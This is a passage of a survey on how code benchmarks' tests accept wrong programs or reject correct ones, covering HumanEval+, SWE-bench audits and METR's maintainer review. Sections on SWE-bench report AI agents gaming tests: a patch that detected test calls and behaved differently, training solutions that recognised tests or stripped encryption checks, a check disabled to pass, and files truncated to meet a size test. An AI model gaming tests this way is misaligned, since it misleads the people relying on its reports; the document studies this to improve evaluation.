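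Stroebl and colleagues measured these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They classed 58 per cent of the problems as easy and 42 per cent as hard. The model's attempts were correct 87 per cent of the time on easy problems and 13 per cent of the time on hard ones. The original tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs. By the formula, a program that passes is correct 96 per cent of the time on easy problems but only 37 per cent of the time on hard ones. The table is calculated from these numbers. Its last column adds one point for a correct program and subtracts one for a wrong program that passes.

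| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.44 |
| unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 |

With unlimited attempts, accuracy levels off at 72 per cent. Most programs that pass the tests on later attempts are wrong, because the model solves the easy problems within an attempt or two and only hard ones remain. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, this model shouldn't attempt the problems at all.

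To check this on real samples, Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per problem from a range of models. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, then used HumanEval+ to judge whether those programs were correct. Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. The weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples were drawn. The pattern on MBPP was similar. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. With lower penalties, the best number varied widely between model families, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

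The ceiling depends on the tests, and much of the effect came from some problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, fewer than 90 per cent of the passing programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Incorrect programs that passed also tended to be worse written, for example by ignoring a naming convention specified in the prompt.

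False rejections do less harm here. If the tests reject a correct program, the model can write another, as long as some correct programs would pass.

### Which measures predict the faults a suite catches

Liu and colleagues tried to find out which of the 750 tests added to each problem mattered. They selected small subsets of HumanEval+ by three criteria and checked how many of GPT-4's 20 wrongly accepted solutions each subset caught.

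- A subset that ran all the same branches of the reference solution caught 4 of the 20, with 11.3 tests per problem on average.
- A subset that detected all the same mutants, the small faults used to calculate a mutation score, caught 9, with 11.4 tests per problem.
- A subset that rejected all the same wrong programs from other models caught 16, with 13.8 tests per problem.

A subset of about 16 tests per problem that met all three criteria caught 17 faulty programs, nearly as many as the full set of 764 tests per problem. These counts are calculated from the published scores. Selecting tests that had exposed other models' mistakes was the best way to find tests that would expose a given model's mistakes, and selecting them by code coverage was the worst.

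Coverage is also a poor measure of a test suite's effectiveness in larger programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, took five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines and built 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests. They made 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3 tests, then 10, and so on, and measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Suites with higher coverage detected more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants detected was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which require the tests to exercise each branch or combination of conditions, were no more informative than counting the lines executed.

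It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a blog post about the study, concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. That holds for random selections from tests that developers thought worth writing, but a large suite isn't necessarily a good one, since 16 chosen tests did almost as well as 764 on HumanEval. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested parts of a program, but not as a target.

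Their measure was artificial faults, which may not resemble the mistakes people make. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They built 480 pairs of test suites, with the suites in each pair differing by one new or improved test that exposed the fault. In 258 of the pairs, that test added no coverage. The existing tests had already run the relevant code without revealing the fault, so a coverage report could not have shown that a test was missing.

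Just and colleagues found that a suite's ability to detect mutants correlated with its ability to detect real faults, independently of coverage and more strongly than coverage did. For 73 per cent of the real faults, they found mutants "coupled" to the fault, meaning that a test that detects the mutants also detects the fault. Another 10 per cent would need new or stronger kinds of mutants, and the remaining 17 per cent had no coupled mutants. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 report on the use of mutation testing at Google as evidence that it is a better way to evaluate tests than coverage.

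Mutation score is therefore the better measure, but about one real fault in six is out of its reach.

### Models trained to write tests

A computer can calculate a mutation score, so the score can serve as a reward for a model that writes tests. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 to write tests using this reward. The model receives a function's description and reference solution and writes a whole test suite at once. The suite's mutation score makes up 80 per cent of the basic reward, and the share of its tests that the reference solution passes makes up the other 20 per cent.

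Huang and colleagues do not reward coverage, because a model could get high coverage with assertions that check almost nothing, such as one that f(x) "is not None".

Two further rewards discourage unnecessary tests. A suite receives a bonus only if no other suite from the same batch does at least as well with fewer tests, or better with no more tests. Each test also receives credit only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite detected, so redundant tests earn nothing.

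On a set of Python library functions, training raised the smallest model's mutation score from 14.5 to 49.9 per cent. The trained model used an average of 2.6 tests and beat an untrained model almost seven times its size, which scored 30.5 per cent. Scores rose less on easier problems, from 69.1 to 81.6 per cent on HumanEval+ and from 58.5 to 67.8 per cent on MBPP+.

The results on competition problems are more informative, because a model could in principle learn to catch only artificial faults. For these problems, Huang and colleagues used wrong programs that human contestants had submitted. The trained model's tests rejected 44.6 per cent of them, up from 11.6 per cent before training. The skill evidently carries over to real mistakes, although the tests still accepted more than half of the wrong programs.

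In a sample of 100 functions, the median function needed three tests before further tests added little, but the number ranged from one to fourteen. Neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted how many it needed.

### Test suites written from a specification

EvalPlus and Ockhamareto both start from a correct program, which doesn't yet exist when someone is writing new software. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether coding agents can write a strong test suite from a written specification alone.

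Their benchmark contains 165 open-source command-line applications, each with an existing reference program and a large test suite. A coding agent wrote a specification for each application that described every behaviour in the reference tests. The researchers then had agents build programs and tests from each specification, looked for failures caused by the specification, and corrected it until few such failures remained. The median specification had 5,600 words, and the median reference suite had 679 tests.

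To measure how well a test suite detects faults, agents also produced an average of 74 faulty versions of each application, each breaking one requirement. In 73 per cent of these versions, only one reference test detected the fault. The full reference suite detected every fault, so a perfect score was possible.

| Agent's model | Faulty versions detected | Tests that the reference program passed | Reference tests that the agent's own program passed |
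|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents evidently understood the specifications, since most of their tests were right and the programs they wrote from the same documents passed most of the reference tests. Even so, the best suite missed nearly half of the faulty versions. Access to the reference program raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 37.7 to 38.1 per cent, while moving from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised the score from 31.3 to 46.5 per cent.

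The agents often tested a feature only once, in its simplest form. One specification described a search command that accepts several files, and the faulty version ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and detected the fault, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only one. Other tests ran the right feature but checked too little. In one faulty version, requesting a completion script for one command-line shell produced a script for a different shell. Claude's test made that request but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the faulty version passed.

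Different agents tended to miss the same faults. Claude Opus 5's suites alone detected 54 per cent of all the faulty versions, and adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to only 59 per cent.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The finding is real, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast because the researchers chose faults that very few tests would detect. Many ordinary faults make several tests fail, so a suite that detects 55 per cent of the chosen faults would probably detect a larger share of ordinary ones. However, the specifications were unusually complete. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 25.5 per cent of the faults when working from the benchmark's specifications and 4.0 per cent when working from the developers' own documents.

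### When added tests reject correct programs

An added test can itself be wrong if its expected output comes from a faulty reference solution. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled an edge case such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was meant to check whether a date was valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests revealed this. If EvalPlus had copied its expected outputs from that solution, a correct program would have failed for accepting 31 December. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

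The maintainers of MBPP+ removed 21 of its 399 problems because the reference solutions were faulty. Stroebl and colleagues then dropped 28 more because the added tests rejected every program, from any model, that had passed the original tests. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers. They dropped another 29 MBPP+ problems and 14 HumanEval+ problems because some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones. In all, about a fifth of MBPP+ was unsuitable for their analysis.

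Some programs fail because the request is vague. One HumanEval problem doesn't specify what to do with an empty list. The reference solution returns an empty list, so a program that reports an error fails, though a user might have accepted either.

Errors in the tests accumulate when a program has to pass all of them. If each of 100 tests has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a correct program passes them all only 37 per cent of the time. Tests written by models are often less reliable than that. On the library functions, the reference solution passed only 68.8 per cent of the tests written by Huang and colleagues' trained model. For Claude Opus 5 on TestSuiteBench, the figure was 96.1 per cent, which would still leave about 20 wrong tests in a suite of 500. The benchmark discards wrong tests before counting the faults detected, but a developer without a reference program can't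 do that automatically.

One way to tolerate some wrong tests is to choose the program that passes the most tests, without requiring it to pass them all. Xu and colleagues worked out how reliable this is. Suppose that there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. Let δ be the share that are right and also expose the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is greater than α, then

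P(choosing a wrong program) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2).

With 16 programs, δ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, about 285 tests are enough to guarantee a risk below 5 per cent. If α rises to 0.2, about 1,140 tests are needed, because halving the gap between δ and α quadruples the number required. If wrong tests are as common as useful ones, the formula gives no guarantee, however many tests there are.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained their test writer in two stages. They first rewarded it for tests that agreed with a reference solution, which lowers α. Once it could do that reliably, they rewarded it only for tests that also made one of the model's own wrong programs fail, which raises δ.

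One experiment tested a small model on TACO, a set of competition problems, before and after training it on both code and tests. Before training, the model solved 5.63 per cent of the problems on a single attempt. Using its own tests to choose among 16 attempts raised that only to 5.78 per cent. After training, it solved 12.31 per cent on a single attempt and 20.52 per cent when it used its tests to choose. Adding the public tests that came with the problems raised the latter figure to 25.18 per cent.

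## SWE-bench: accepted patches that do not fix the issue

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests language models on fixing problems in real software rather than writing ten-line functions. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code. A GitHub user reports a problem as an "issue". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change that usually contains a fix and tests for it. The project's maintainers merge the change if they are satisfied with it.

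In each task, a model receives the project's code from just before the fix and the text of the issue, then writes a patch. The benchmark then adds the tests from the pull request and runs them. Some fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check that the problem is gone. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that existing features still work. A patch counts as a solution if it passes all the tests. The model never sees these tests, so it can't keep revising its patch until they pass, the way the older repair tools did.

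In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the developers flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that could reject valid solutions and discarded 68.3 per cent in all. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from the remainder and called them SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, each with a written list of requirements.

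A developer who writes tests for a pull request already knows which fix they will run on. A few checks that the reported problem is gone may be enough, because reviewers can also read the code. SWE-bench uses those same checks to judge patches from any model. The checks may miss mistakes that the original developer would never have made, and they may depend on details that another programmer would have chosen differently. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks tests in other files.

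### A patch that switched off a check

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, does not allow a point in the plane to have an imaginary coordinate. It normally evaluates expressions as it builds them, but users can turn this off. One user reported that with evaluation off, creating even the point (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates.

SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates was faulty. It computed the imaginary part of each coordinate and raised an error if Python treated the result as true. With evaluation on, the imaginary part of 1 is 0, which Python treats as false, but with evaluation off, it remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever its value. The developers fixed this by making the check test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory instead made the check run only when evaluation is on.

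| Point requested | Evaluation | Original code | Developers' fix | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | off | error | point created | point created |
| (*i*, 1) | off | error | error | point created |
| (*i*, 1) | on | error | error | error |

CodeStory's patch passes the benchmark's tests, which don't include the case in the second row. The patch resolves the user's complaint, but it also removes the protection against invalid points whenever evaluation is off. GenProg's patches similarly removed overflow checks, although GenProg, unlike CodeStory, had no issue to read.

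### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' fix

The SymPy example comes from Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They examined 877 accepted patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's full test suite, including the files that the benchmark leaves out. This exposed 68 patches, or 7.8 per cent, that broke something the developers' fix did not.

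PatchDiff is a tool built to find the faults that no existing test would catch. It searches for functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to remove those with unstable results. On a subset of 133 accepted patches, it found a difference in behaviour for 56. Two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests.

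Over the full set, PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6 per cent of the accepted patches. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't make clear which behaviour the user wanted. Later papers sometimes mistakenly cite 29.6 per cent as the share of accepted patches that were wrong.

One of the undecided patches addressed a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that occurred when users tried to save a figure object to disk. The agent's patch stopped the crash by discarding the figure's link to its drawing surface, and the link was still missing when the figure was reloaded. The developers' fix restored the link after reloading. The issue did not require this, so Wang and colleagues left the patch unclassified.

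Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, 6 fixed it only for some inputs, 3 made unrelated changes and 2 contained plain coding errors. Half of the 22 passed every test the developers had written. Extrapolating from the sample suggests that about 11 per cent of accepted patches were wrong and that they inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The true share could be much higher if many of the undecided cases were wrong too.

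### Building stronger test suites

PatchDiff compares one patch at a time, and people must then judge whether the patch is correct. Other researchers have tried to strengthen the test suites so that the benchmark can reject wrong patches automatically.

The first such tool for SWE-bench, UTBoost (2025), gives a language model the issue and the surrounding code and asks it to write more tests. In a comparison in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), these tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, about 1 per cent.

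*Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced STING, which first looks for specific weaknesses in the existing tests. It makes altered versions of the developers' fix, some by applying 32 fixed rules, such as swapping "and" for "or", and others by prompting a language model for a plausible but slightly wrong fix. If an altered version passes the existing tests, STING requests a new test that the developers' fix passes and the altered version fails.

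At least one altered version survived the tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77 per cent). Alterations made by rules survived in 50 tasks, and those made by the language model survived in 380. In a manual sample, the most common reason was that the tests tried too few inputs. Some survivors may have been correct, because the filter that removes harmless alterations relies partly on a model's judgement. STING produced usable tests for only 211 tasks, so 77 per cent probably overestimates the share of test suites with a gap that matters.

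One of these gaps was in Django, a web framework. Its `escape()` function rewrites special characters so that they are safe to put in a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, reverses this when it processes links. The issue was a request to change the format that `escape()` uses. The developers updated both functions. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests never sent escaped text through `urlize()`. STING's new test does this and checks the final link.

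STING has several safeguards against rejecting valid fixes. Its tests may use only the program's public functions. They must pass on the developers' fix and on versions of it that STING has rewritten without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. A language model then screens out tests that depend on how the fix was written. The rewriting and screening removed 23 per cent of the candidate tests and left 1,014. The remaining tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, about 8.5 per cent of those the benchmark had accepted. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the rejections and found one doubtful case.

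### What SWE-ABS rejected

SWE-ABS builds its tests in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. The model then loosens any new tests that depend on incidental details of that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. SWE-ABS also finds nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and has the model write tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

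The second stage checks the new test suite against patches that a model tries to make subtly wrong but still able to pass the original tests. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each patch is really wrong. If a wrong patch passes the new suite, SWE-ABS adds a test to catch it. If a patch turns out to be harmless but the suite rejects it, SWE-ABS loosens the test responsible.

Yu and colleagues applied the new suites to the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. The suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78 per cent. All 30 agents changed rank. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, dropping it from first place to fifth. Of the 394 accepted patches from that agent, UTBoost's tests rejected 5, STING's 32 and SWE-ABS's 83.

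The attack stage contributed much more than the coverage step. The model's initial tests changed at least one verdict in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding the attacks raised it to 251. Coverage was similarly unhelpful for choosing tests on HumanEval.

Two of the researchers classified a sample of 100 rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, 7 to confusion between data types, 6 to mishandled boundary cases and 5 to other causes. The team's later conference slides give 46, 29, 13 and 12 per cent for the same four groups. The people classifying the patches agreed only moderately well. Faulty logic and incomplete fixes were the most common problems in both versions, but the exact proportions are uncertain.

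A language model's safeguards did not keep all the new tests fair. When the researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which the added tests accepted only patches that shared some peculiarity of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests before calculating the main results. If those tasks are excluded, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of valid patches that the suite rejects, which nobody measured.

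Even the paper's leading example is debatable. The issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. SWE-ABS added a test with a non-text password, and 25 accepted patches crashed on it, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. A strict reader would consider the conversion part of a proper fix, while others might consider it an extra.

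### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

The studies above mostly started from patches that agents had written to try to fix the issue. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked how many tasks had tests that would accept a wrong patch if a model deliberately tried to write one. The model was given the issue, the tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. It could propose up to three patches for each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Astropy and Django projects.

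The first version of this audit, in June 2026, reported that 14 tasks (28.6 per cent) accepted a wrong patch. Rajan later compared every passing patch with the developers' fix, partly by running both on extra inputs. In 3 of the 14 tasks, the patch counted as wrong was actually the correct fix. This correction lowered the rate to 22.4 per cent, but a stronger attacker then raised it again.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the fix | Tasks where it differed on a case stated in the issue |
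|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the number of wrong programs a suite accepts depends on who writes the programs, as with HumanEval. The last column is the safer measure, because a patch that differs from the developers' fix only on a case nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative. Some of the attacks also count as tampering under the definition used here, such as an Astropy patch that detected when a test was calling it and behaved differently.

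Honest errors had also reached training data. SWE-smith is a public collection of coding tasks, and its makers trained a model on agents' solutions that had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these solutions whose text differed from the reference fix. Of those, 169 gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the issue described, and a language model judged 60 of them, or 6.9 per cent of the 873, to be wrong fixes. Two further reviews by models gave figures between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, but no person labelled these cases. One of the wrong fixes removed the encryption and signature checks from a login service. A few others contained code that recognised the tests, but most were simply incomplete.

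### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI examined failures instead of accepted patches. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks, chiefly tests so strict that they rejected correct work, rather than tests too weak to catch incorrect work. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned, and another 5.1 per cent had other problems.

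In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue asked for diagrams to include type information. The developers' solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. Another task came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three separate issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

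OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the sample was bound to contain many unfair tests, and its rate of flawed tasks doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all fair, the flawed tasks in the sample would make up about 16 per cent of the 500. The sample was also poorly suited to finding loose tests, since a task that accepts wrong patches is easier to pass.

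A model can pass tests like these from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to complete from their descriptions. One required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added that setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

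About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent.

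The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. Both figures are much lower than the SWE-ABS result, in which added tests changed at least one verdict in 97 of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, but the criteria differed. The engineers judged whether a suite was bad enough to make the task invalid, while SWE-ABS counts a task if its new tests reject even one accepted patch. OpenAI's filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that passed.

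### Loose and strict at once

The same benchmark can therefore accept many wrong patches and reject many correct ones. Even a single test suite can make both errors. The Pylint tests would reject a good solution with the wrong function name and might well accept a bad solution with the right one.

The two errors can also cancel out in a total score. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers audited its tests and then regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them, or about 9 per cent. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the number of passing programs rose by only four.

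The earlier formula for what a pass is worth assumed that correct programs always pass. If a suite rejects a share r of correct programs, it becomes

P(correct | pass) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f).

Suppose half of all patches are correct, and the test suite accepts 20 per cent of incorrect patches and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones. The pass rate is then 50 per cent, which matches the true share of correct patches, even though one passing patch in five is wrong. Now suppose stricter tests accept only 5 per cent of incorrect patches but reject 40 per cent of correct ones. About 92 per cent of passing patches are now correct, but the pass rate falls to 32.5 per cent. If these tests determined the reward in training, 40 per cent of correct patches would also go unrewarded.

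The usual way of writing new tests makes such a bad exchange likely, though not inevitable. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the behaviour that the existing tests check, the behaviour that the task requires and the behaviour of the developers' fix. In a well-formed task, each is contained in the next, so the fix does everything required and also some incidental things that the task leaves open. New tests should cover more of what the task requires. A model that writes tests by studying the fix can easily test the incidental behaviour too. A model that reads only the task description avoids this, but its tests may expect the wrong answer, and nothing will reveal the mistake.

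In TestJack, a model writes tests from the task description, and the developers' fix must pass them. A second model, instructed not to infer requirements from the fix, then decides whether the description calls for the tested behaviour. This is a sensible division of work, but it depends on the tasks being well formed. OpenAI's examples show that many tasks have original tests that check things the task never asked for.

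Running new tests on the correct fix is worthwhile. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches it had found, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' fix. Some imported the wrong file or expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. This check is only a minimum, because a test can pass on the correct fix and still reject every other valid solution.

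The same problem affects tasks used for training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a set built in the style of SWE-bench. In 1,091 tasks (48 per cent), the tests rejected an alternative fix that language models judged valid, although two families of models disagreed about 128 of these. The paper proposes adding the missing requirement to the task description without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts to do this succeeded.

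### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is the largest repair so far. Automatic audits checked for defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the findings. The project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. When the tests required something the instructions hadn't mentioned, the engineers usually added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the fix, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

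For example, one task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the tests required it to use the folder name without the ".app" ending, a requirement missing from the instructions. No system had solved the task before, but all five that the researchers tried solved it once the instructions included the requirement.

This method reduces false rejections without making the tests more lenient. It does little about false acceptances, because the engineers didn't write new tests. They discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, including one in which a cache that stored nothing would have passed. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4 per cent of the remaining 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues infer from this that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1 per cent of tasks on a correctly graded benchmark.

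Rajan deliberately tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 of the repaired tasks and succeeded on 23, so "correctly graded" is too strong. One of those patches added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two used in the tests. A benchmark can therefore become fairer to correct patches while still accepting wrong ones. Because Rajan was looking for wrong patches that would pass, the result doesn't show that Claude's 99.4 per cent contains many wrong solutions.

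### How wrong does a patch have to be?

Newer benchmarks have not ended the disagreement about how many accepted patches are wrong. TestJack examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks, three of them designed to avoid weak tests. It judged that 34.4 per cent of these attempts violated a requirement of the task. Counting these as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent. In one case, a program had to produce a compressed file smaller than another. The tests compared only the sizes, so the model's code passed by cutting off the end of any file that was too long, which left the file unreadable.

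TestJack rejected 43.5 per cent of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks. Rajan's audit of DeepSWE confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9 per cent. The audits covered different models and attempts, but this can hardly account for such a large difference.

Rajan's intermediate results suggest a better explanation, which is that the audits may agree fairly well about how often accepted patches differ from the reference solution and disagree mainly about how often the difference matters. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. That is 40 per cent, close to TestJack's figure. Two language models then had to agree that a patch was wrong, which left 47. A stricter review confirmed 12 of these as wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Yao and colleagues use a much weaker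 standard, requiring only a failing test that one reviewing model considers valid.

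## Maintainers' review of code that passed

The audits of SWE-bench patches differed mainly in how wrong a patch had to be to count as a failure. In an open-source project, the maintainers make that judgement when they decide whether to merge a change. They consider whether it works and whether the next person to edit the code will be able to understand it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

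### METR's blind review

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one was from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one was from pytest, which runs tests. Of the changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The changes came from five models. The oldest was the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

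METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project, restored to its state when the issue was open. It asked the maintainers to review the change much as they would any other, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted the change or requested revisions, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR made the task a little easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

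Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's work on 34 per cent of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50 per cent. This corrects for false rejections, assuming that maintainers reject acceptable changes from models as often as those from people.

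The merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted figure. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 40 per cent of the AI changes that passed the tests, or a little under 60 per cent after the adjustment. METR's own summary is that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged.

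The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the figures don't show whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or one person's.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this with the 31 failing changes, which included a valid fix for only 1 of 27 issues. That is a much lower share than OpenAI found among tasks that a model often failed, but neither sample was random. If more good changes fail the tests than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than 24.2 points.

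Maintainers' review lowered some models' results more than others'. METR estimated the length of task each model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5's estimate fell from 39 minutes based on the tests to 2 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 31 minutes to 6. These estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

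### Why maintainers rejected passing code

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a change.

- **Core functionality:** the change doesn't fix the issue, or the fix has bugs.
- **Damage to other code:** the change breaks something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, say, or ignores the project's standards.

Another test could in principle catch any failure of the core function, if somebody thinks of the right input. Tests can also catch damage to other code. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, they found that the right test sometimes already existed.

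Unit tests can't measure code quality, however many there are, because they check only what a program does. Two programs that behave identically on every input will pass the same tests.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Its authors work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Their benchmark grades code by criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. One task, in a C++ project, was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the standard error stream.

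The user sees the same text either way, but this version fails the maintainer's criteria. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. A test of the current output can't detect this fault, because it would appear only after that change.

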